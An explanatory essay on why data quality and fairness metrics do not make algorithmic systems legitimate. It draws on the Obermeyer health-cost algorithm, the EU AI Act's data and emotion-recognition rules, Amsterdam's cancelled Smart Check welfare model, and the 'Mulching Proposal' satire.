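Completeness is the share of required values that a dataset contains. If the bank has 2,000 applications with ten fields each and 19,600 of the 20,000 values are present, the data are 98% complete. Even so, the 400 missing values might all be the incomes of self-employed people.

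A dataset is representative if the people in it resemble those the model will score. If self-employed people make up 15% of applicants but only 5% of the records, the bank can collect more of their records or give the existing ones more weight. Neither remedy works for people the bank refused, since it has no repayment records for them.

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as "defaulted" or "repaid". To check label accuracy, the bank might have staff re-examine 200 loans recorded as defaults. If ten were recorded as defaults only because the bank's system had lost the payments, 95% of those labels were right.

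Documentation records where the data came from, why they were collected, how they were labelled and what they leave out. It doesn't correct the data by itself, but a bank that buys a dataset needs to know who is in it to judge whether it suits local applicants.

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong label, as happened with an algorithm that American health systems used widely.

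### Cost as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

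Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. This is true on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Because the algorithm learned from this lower spending, it gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as ill.

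To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance, so 46.5% measures the disparity and is not a forecast of what a corrected algorithm would achieve.

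In a second experiment, the researchers trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores in each.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
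| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the patients the model selected. The model became better at finding sick patients, its intended purpose, and worse at finding expensive ones.

A data quality check would have found little wrong with the cost records, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as "well measured". A completeness check wouldn't have helped, because a visit that a patient never made leaves no blank field. The algorithm also nearly passed a fairness test, calibration for cost, since Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The failure was in construct validity, because cost was a biased measure of need.

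Doctors corrected only a little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each score.

Cost was an understandable choice of label, because the programme existed partly to save money and an actuarial review of ten widely used algorithms had also evaluated them by how well they predicted cost. Illness is an imperfect label too, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

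After the researchers found the error, the manufacturer reproduced it in its own data on almost 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined illness and cost, which reduced by 84% the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores. The researchers could detect the bias only because the hospital had linked records of costs, diagnoses, test results and race, so a hospital with poor records might have had the same bias without being able to find it.

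### Weak evidence behind benchmarks

People who build tests for language models also have to choose what to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading computing conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

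Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which matters when scores are close. If one model answers 82% of 500 questions correctly and another 80%, the difference could easily be chance, and a buyer who chose the first model as "safer" might not have got a safer model.

The review covers papers published up to 2024, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators gave no evidence that it is. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The low rate of statistical testing is probably the most reliable of these findings, because checking whether a paper contains a test takes less judgement than deciding whether a definition is contested.

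One way to assess validity is to check whether several measures of the same thing agree, as Desai and colleagues did with bias benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical model in which scores on several mathematics benchmarks reflect a shared ability plus errors specific to each benchmark. But measures can agree because they share a flaw. If a hospital measured need by cost, appointments and prescriptions, the three measures would agree well, but all of them would miss patients who couldn't get to a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues found that their three models' predictions were highly correlated, even though one put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as another.

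### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train and test such systems must be relevant to the intended purpose, represent the people concerned well enough, contain as few errors and gaps as possible, and suit the place and setting where the system will operate. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people, and keep track of where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them.

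Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. This requirement is the most directly relevant to the health-care algorithm. Its manufacturer would have had to state that cost represented need, and a reviewer could then have asked whether that was equally true for all patients. But the article does not specify what evidence an assumption needs, and a developer could write down a bad one in good faith.

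Finding the bias also required knowing patients' race, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. A provision added in 2026, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep the data secure, refuse others access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Developers of systems outside the high-risk category may do the same, but this provision does not require them to look for bias.

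According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Article 10 starts to apply with the Act's other high-risk rules on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

### Emotion recognition

Some companies sell software that infers emotions from faces or voices. Its labels are hard to check because there is no independent record of what a person felt. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on recognising emotion in speech. About 64% of the papers used at least one of six popular datasets, four of which consist of acted emotions. The labels often come from listeners, so even an accurate label may record how a speaker sounded rather than what the speaker felt. Of the 16 papers that gave healthcare as a motive, 11 tested their software almost entirely on acted speech.

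There are similar doubts about reading emotions from faces. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* summarises a review in which Barrett and colleagues examined more than 1,000 published findings and challenged the common belief that anger, sadness and four other emotions each have a reliable facial expression. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes research that found that actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions, and that similar expressions did not reliably convey the same emotion. Portraying an emotion is different from feeling it, so this is indirect evidence about everyday life. Still, the finding is a problem for any dataset that labels every scowl as anger.

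If researchers solved these problems and built software that could reliably detect an employee's anger, critics could no longer object that it doesn't work, but they would have more reason to object that her employer has no right to know she is angry.

The staff in Sun's study had more protection than a data quality check would require. Four ceiling cameras recorded 49 employees over 30 months. The employees signed a consent form every year and could withdraw later. Signing was not a condition of employment, and Sun reports no adverse consequences for people who declined. The public data contain hourly averages under random codes, with no images, and the terms of use forbid using them for employment decisions.

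Even so, the signatures don't establish that the employees agreed freely. The cameras were part of a monitoring programme the employer had started before the research, and staff were told in writing that the data could be used for internal management. An employee might sign because refusing could look disloyal, and her form would be identical to a willing colleague's, so no check on the dataset could distinguish the two cases.

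Sun also tried to predict which employees would leave from their facial expressions in their first 30 days of data. The best model scored 0.79 on one common measure, where 0.5 is guesswork, but Sun attributes the inflated result to a flaw in that way of testing. A sounder measure gave 0.52. Better data might improve the prediction, but they would not settle whether an employer may search workers' faces for signs that they want to quit.

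*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that existing frameworks cover who protects emotion data and where companies may use emotion AI, but not who has the final say over what an emotion means. If software labels an employee as angry and she says she was concentrating, her manager has to decide which to accept. She could be wrong, since people do misjudge their own feelings, but if the manager accepts the label, she loses a say in something that most people would expect to know best about themselves.

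European law treats the quality of an inference and its legitimacy as separate problems. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most uses of software that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education. Recital 44 of the Act justifies the ban partly by the software's limited reliability and partly by its intrusiveness in places where one side has power over the other. Better data could one day make the software reliable, but it would not reduce employees' dependence on their employers.

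In a survey that Wong and colleagues cite, 49% of people seeking help favoured tools that predict mental health risks. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety uses. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of wellbeing, such as detecting stress or burnout. The programme in Sun's study, which the employer ran to monitor wellbeing, would therefore probably be illegal in the EU.

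Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it, so Article 10's data rules will apply. Privacy law may still forbid particular uses. In 2022, for example, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recordings of people's voices. But under the AI Act alone, a shop could use software built on accurate, representative and well-documented data to infer its customers' emotions, and would break the law if it used the same software on its cashiers.

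## What happened when Amsterdam followed the recommended methods?

Amsterdam spent more than four years on a model to screen welfare applications and cancelled it after a few months of live use. The city chose a model that people could read, left out demographic data, consulted outsiders, tested for bias and corrected some of the bias it found. In the live trial, the model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. Some critics had said from the start that the city should not build such a system, however well it scored.

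The evidence from Amsterdam is unusually good. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent researchers have evaluated public-sector systems in use. But Amsterdam gave its code to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, ran their tests on confidential records, and sent them only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the city could have sent false numbers, though the journalists saw no sign of it. A bigger worry is that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

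### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the whole government resigned in 2021. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives a figure of over 20,000, perhaps partly because it counts families rather than parents.

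Amsterdam's own welfare checks had also been intrusive. Until 2007 its policy was to visit every applicant's home. More recently, a caseworker has read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

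### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city aimed to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. Anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

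Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation but did not automatically reject them. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, describes three further steps, in which one employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third decided.

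The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past decisions can inherit their biases. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could also flag that group too often.

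The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not.

### Four measures of one model

The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022 and had investigators re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed bias against migrants and men. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city also published its own guidance on such problems, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), that May.

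Lighthouse Reports published detailed figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, using the original model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
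| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but against Dutch applicants on the last. The last measure showed this bias because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The figures also reveal the base rates. If p is the share of a group that was worth investigating, then:

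false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 17.68/43.88, or 0.403, so p is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, it is 13.70/25.86, or 0.530, so p is about 47%. It also follows that the model flagged 59% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and only 44% of the Dutch ones. These base rates come from investigators' judgements, so they are not the shares of each group that cheated, and any prejudice in those judgements would affect every row of the table except the first.

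Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as a measure of efficiency that neglected the effect on vulnerable groups. But equalising the false positive share leaves false positive rates unequal when base rates differ. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, its false positive rate would still have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. The city would have met its target, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their files would have been more likely to be flagged for investigation than Dutch applicants in the same position.

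Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict between measures when it calls it "mathematically guaranteed" that, if base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will increase bias in the false discovery rate, the flagging rate or both. The impossibility theorem only rules out closing all the gaps completely unless prediction is perfect. Suppose the city had randomly discarded one in ten flags on non-Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate would have fallen from 43.9% to 39.5% and their flagging rate from 53.0% to 47.7%, narrowing both gaps, while the share of their flags that were wrong would have stayed at 33.3%. This would be a poor policy because it would discard about 35 correct flags for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Still, it shows that a city can sometimes reduce one gap without widening the others, and officials who believe otherwise may give up on reducing bias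 too early.

### Correcting the data

The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 as five sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter makes both totals 50. Among the remaining cases, the 40 non-Western applicants count as one and a quarter each and the 60 Western applicants as five sixths, so those totals are also 50, and the weighted data no longer show any link between nationality and the label. These figures are invented, but the city changed the weights in the same directions.

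The correction almost equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, which was the measure the city had chosen. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew too. The city had not noticed because it never checked whether applicants had children.

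Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, predicted this type of problem in a letter to officials. He warned that reweighting by nationality might help migrants as a whole but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Kearns and colleagues had described the same problem of overlapping groups in 2018.

### The pilot

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Sources differ on the dates: April to July in the Algorithm Register, which lists September as the system's end date; April to August in the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam; and June to August in Lighthouse Reports.

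They also disagree about the results. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved it. The city's summary instead says that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is probably more reliable, since they obtained the pilot's error counts. But neither side had an ideal comparison. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. (The joint investigation says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

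The bias had reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch people.

The 22% is a relative figure, and without the underlying counts we cannot easily tell how much of it was chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. A difference of 18 people could easily be luck. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 160 and 195, and luck would be less likely to explain the gap. This may partly explain why the city called its analysis inconclusive while the journalists reported a clear reversal.

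### Why did the bias reverse?

Only the excess of flags has a fairly clear explanation. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. That makes a cut-off of 0.56 much less strict than it looks. In training data split evenly between the two labels, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. If 7 in 100 real applications are worth investigating, the odds for the same application become 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, a probability of about 9%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the caseworkers' 7% is the true rate and that the training cases otherwise resembled ordinary ones. But it suggests that the city may have been sending people to investigators on very weak evidence. Lighthouse Reports also thinks that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

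A low cut-off doesn't explain why the extra mistakes fell on women and Dutch nationals, and Lighthouse Reports does not offer a cause. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality once the city used the model on a different mix of applicants, and the city had not tried to correct for gender. The city found that its caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Investigators' verdicts determined who counted as wrongly flagged by both the model and the caseworkers, so the pattern might come partly from how investigators judged different groups, though nobody has tested this.

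In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### The Participation Council's objection

In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the Participation Council had told the city to stop. City staff had presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and further meetings did not persuade it. The council objected to particular features, such as age, and the city removed them. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

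The council's remaining objection was that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made processing everyone's personal data to find them "disproportionate". Out of 1,000 applicants, 30 would be dishonest and 970 honest. Even a model that caught 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged just 5% of honest applicants would flag 24 dishonest people and about 49 honest ones. Smart Check was looking for serious errors as well as fraud, so the real ratio might have been better. But greater accuracy would only partly answer the council, which also objected to the intrusion on people the model never flagged.

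In 2020 a court in The Hague accepted a similar argument when it ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that, in the court's view, the law behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The ruling doesn't establish that Smart Check was illegal, but it treats proportionality as a separate requirement.

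Others object to risk profiling itself. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling algorithms in government and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026). De Zwart told the journalists that Amsterdam had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on what was still a bad idea. He questions whether a government may judge people at all by predictions based on past behaviour.

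### The case for the city

In response to the objection that the system was disproportionate, the city said that people already faced investigation and that a more accurate screen would mean fewer needless investigations. This is a serious argument, because an applicant might well accept a computer reading her file if it made a stranger less likely to inspect her home. But it depends on the model being more accurate, which the pilot did not establish.

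Defenders also point out that cancelling Smart Check sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose biases nobody at the city had tried to correct systematically. A month before the cancellation, the city's executive had also argued that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias, in its reply to the local audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023).

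Unequal treatment by Dutch benefits agencies extends beyond a few algorithms. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. When the journalists asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, about discrimination by Amsterdam's caseworkers, she said the council had always complained of it. She can consistently oppose both biased caseworkers and biased models. But the city must still decide what to do in practice, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

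The other defence is that testing worked. The city measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison, which organisations rarely do, and it stopped a faulty system after about 1,600 applications, whereas the national government's childcare scandal lasted six years. This was a real achievement of measurement, although applicants whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot may have faced delayed payments and questions about their finances.

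Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. Groot Wassink had made that certainty a condition for continuing. Similarly, Rotterdam wrote in the Algorithm Register that it stopped developing an improved welfare model because it could not rule out a link between the model's inputs and people's origin. Certainty is too strict as a statistical test, because no sample of 1,600 people can prove that a model treats every group alike. Amsterdam's caseworkers would have failed the same test. Requiring certainty makes more sense as a political judgement that, after the childcare scandal, the government had lost the right to experiment on this group.

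### What better metrics could have fixed

Much of what went wrong was technical. The city could have set the cut-off using a realistic share of problem cases, and checked the results for parents and for overlapping groups. It could have published a margin of error with each gap between groups, and had caseworkers screen the pilot applications independently to learn whether the model was an improvement. It could also have had two investigators judge the same files without seeing each other's verdicts, to find out how reliable the labels were. With these changes and another year, the city might have built a model that was more accurate and more even-handed than its caseworkers.

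That model would still have used every applicant's data to look for a small number of errors, so the Participation Council would have had the same objection that this was disproportionate. Better metrics could inform that dispute, for example by counting the needless investigations the model prevented, but someone would still have to decide how many would justify scoring every applicant. The city would also have had to decide, without a metric to settle it, whether to spread wrongful investigations evenly across whole groups or only across the people in them who had done nothing wrong.

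De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could make the same errors as Smart Check with much milder results, since a person wrongly picked out would receive an unnecessary letter rather than be investigated.

However, a system meant to help people still needs safeguards against other uses. Since 2022 the national benefits service has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 had accepted help by June 2024. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the service still uses the algorithm despite serious flaws that the national audit office identified in May 2025. Among other things, the auditors found that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers'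 notes on conversations with parents.

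## Can a system pass every test and still be wrong?

A system can pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests don't assess its purpose. "A Mulching Proposal", a satire from 2019, describes a company that uses a fair and transparent algorithm to turn old people into food. Passing every test is also hard, because improving a system on one kind of metric often makes it worse on another.

### Conflicts between the metrics

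Fairness and privacy often conflict. Many developers protect the people in their training data with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the model would turn out almost the same without any one person's record. To achieve it, they add random noise during training and limit how much each record can change the model. The model can usually still learn the patterns of a group with 10,000 records, but it may not learn those of a group with 50.

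*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) compares ordinary and private training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, a model was right 97.8% of the time, with a gap of about 9 percentage points between groups of images. Private training reduced overall accuracy to roughly 90% to 92% and widened the gap to between 26 and 36 points. The conflict between privacy and fairness isn't inevitable, since on another dataset the gap stayed below one point after the researchers tuned the training settings. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes a training method that limits the damage to small groups.

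The same problem can have more serious consequences than a misread digit. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) cites an analysis of the differential privacy method adopted for the 2020 US census. The method reduced the recorded population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average, and these counts affect how much federal funding a community receives.

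Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy. If developers give a small group's records more influence so that the model predicts better for that group, an attacker may more easily work out whose records are in the training data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups faced the greatest risk, even when researchers had applied methods for improving fairness.

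Explanations can leak information too. Each counterfactual explanation reveals a change that would reverse the bank's decision, and someone who collects enough of them can build a close copy of the model. Developers can add privacy protection to the explanations, but *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that they must then trade privacy off against the explanations' faithfulness and the model's usefulness.

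Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) write in *Implementing Responsible AI* that whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on the amount of data. Training a model on deliberately altered examples makes it harder to fool. When data are scarce, this can also raise accuracy by stopping the model from memorising accidental details, but when data are plentiful, it usually lowers accuracy. Some of the ten interactions they list between such goals are helpful. For example, openness about a system can expose unfairness and create pressure to correct it.

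*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that goals such as fairness and robustness conflict because each requires a model's output to stay the same under a different kind of change. It suggests that a better understanding of causes could reduce these conflicts. Until then, developers have to decide how much each goal matters.

Suppose the bank scores two versions of its loan model from 0 to 100. Version A gets 90 for fairness and 60 for privacy, and version B gets 70 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If fairness counts double, A wins by 80 to 75. The choice of weights decides which model the bank uses. To make that choice, the bank must compare the harm of worse predictions for one group with the harm of a greater risk of exposing customers' data, an ethical judgement that neither score contains. Sanderson and colleagues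 warn that developers may make this judgement haphazardly, by letting one principle dominate.

### A fair way to turn people into food

Suppose a company has resolved these conflicts and scores well on everything. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as an audit report, describes something close to this. Its fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds up elderly people to make substitutes for hash browns, bananas and butter. The company has run short of volunteers, so an algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, and another program picks out those who look over 60 in photographs. Drones then collect them.

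The auditors check the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, and find it biased. It selects 44.6% of white men to be killed, but only 11.2% of African-American women and 3.2% of white trans women. The company responds by collecting data on 3,000 more people, after which the selection rates for all 30 combinations of race and gender lie between 41.2% and 56.9%, with the rate for white men unchanged. The company has come close to parity by killing more people in the other groups, which is an extreme case of levelling down.

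(The improved system would still fail the 80% rule. The share of people it spares ranges from 43.1% to 58.8%, and the first figure is only 0.73 of the second. Logan-Nolan could solve this by killing exactly half of every group.)

For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects can speak to a customer service operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if the company made a mistake, it offers a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, including how many birthday cards the person received from relatives.

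*A Mulching Proposal* discusses the complaint that it treats the algorithm's moral problems as faults in data and deployment, and so ignores "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, applies the same satire to pluralistic alignment, which means training AI models to reflect the values of different communities. Its fictional company, ValueMulch, lets each community choose a moral code and uses that code to select people to kill. It measures success by how closely the share of each group it kills matches the share the community wanted. For groups that include immigrants, disabled people and dissidents, the error never exceeds 0.04. The company also uses a safety benchmark which, it concedes, "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used".

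The sequel also raises a problem with the standard itself. If a community wants its dissidents dead, a model that complies gets a perfect score for agreement. A defender of pluralistic alignment could reply that developers can rule out some actions whatever a community prefers. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement that those actions are wrong, which the agreement score can't provide.

In an author's note, Hong and colleagues drop the joke and make the fairly modest argument that if treating values as a technical problem enables systems to do harm, "then perhaps this framing is not enough". They add that their work "does not intend to argue that all alignment practices are evil".

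### How much does the satire prove?

A system could score well on fairness, explainability, robustness and data quality and still be wrong because it kills people for food. Good scores on those metrics are therefore not enough to make a system ethically acceptable, and the completeness claim is false. Logan-Nolan is fictional, but one possible counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that certain scores are always sufficient.

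The audit of Logan-Nolan leaves out robustness and data quality, and a ten-second appeal is hardly accountability, so a defender might say that the system doesn't really pass. But it is easy to change the example to close these gaps. Suppose that slight changes to a photograph never affect the selection, that every record is correct, and that an independent judge spends a year on each case and frees anyone the system has misclassified. The company would then kill only people who really were old and friendless. It would still be treating them merely as a means, in Kant's phrase, and most people who have never read Kant would be just as appalled.

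Another answer is to add a metric, such as the number of people a system kills. This would catch Logan-Nolan, and the satire doesn't prove that every set of metrics must be incomplete. However, people would choose to count these deaths because they had already judged the killing wrong, and the new metric would help them apply that judgement.

Metrics can still be useful even if the argument is right. A bank needs to compare its errors across groups to find out whether it wrongly refuses good applicants from one group far more often than from another. The argument also doesn't show that real systems resemble the satire. Nobody defends killing people for food, but plenty of reasonable people support checking welfare applications, and how well a system does that affects whether the benefits justify the intrusion. Smart Check would have been easier to defend if it had clearly reduced the number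 of needless investigations.

The satire suggests sorting objections to real systems by whether they would disappear if the system worked perfectly. The sick patients who missed out on extra care because an algorithm treated cost as need would have had much less to complain about if it had measured need correctly. But an employee whose employer monitors her emotions would have more to complain about if the software became reliable.

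### Does anyone believe the completeness claim?

Critics might say, with some justification, that the satire attacks a view nobody holds. Singapore presents its AI Verify toolkit only as a way to verify a system's performance, and the European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work, partly for reasons that would still apply if the software were accurate.

Companies that sell AI systems are less cautious. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) collects some of their claims. HireVue advertised its hiring software as "Fast. Fair. Flexible.", and the lender Upstart promised that future versions of its model "will continue to be fair". Most developers of such tools claimed they were fair but rarely defined fairness. Sellers thus offer fairness and accuracy as reasons to buy, though buyers may want other reasons as well.

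How audits and certificates are used is more revealing. In Amsterdam, bad test results stopped the welfare model, but the Participation Council's objection to its purpose did not. The trust marks that Papademas and colleagues examined also focused much less on the planning stage than on later ones. If only a bad score can stop a system, a good score is enough in practice for it to go ahead, even if everyone involved would deny the completeness claim. One city and one catalogue can't establish how common this is, but they show that the satire describes a real practice.

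### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues criticise a large class of real systems, and their argument does not depend on the systems having an indefensible purpose. They call this class predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example, but software that merely applies rules written by officials is not. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely.

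They argue that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developers can justify them, because the systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency the developers promise. They raise seven objections.

| Objection | Example | Could better measurement answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra teaching won't help | Largely, by testing what each kind of help achieves |
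| The predicted outcome differs from the real goal | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests | Partly, because some goals are impossible to observe directly |
| New cases differ from the training data | In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Largely, by testing and adjusting the tool locally |
| People's futures are hard to predict | COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs, was about as accurate as a simple model with two | It can reveal the limit but not remove it |
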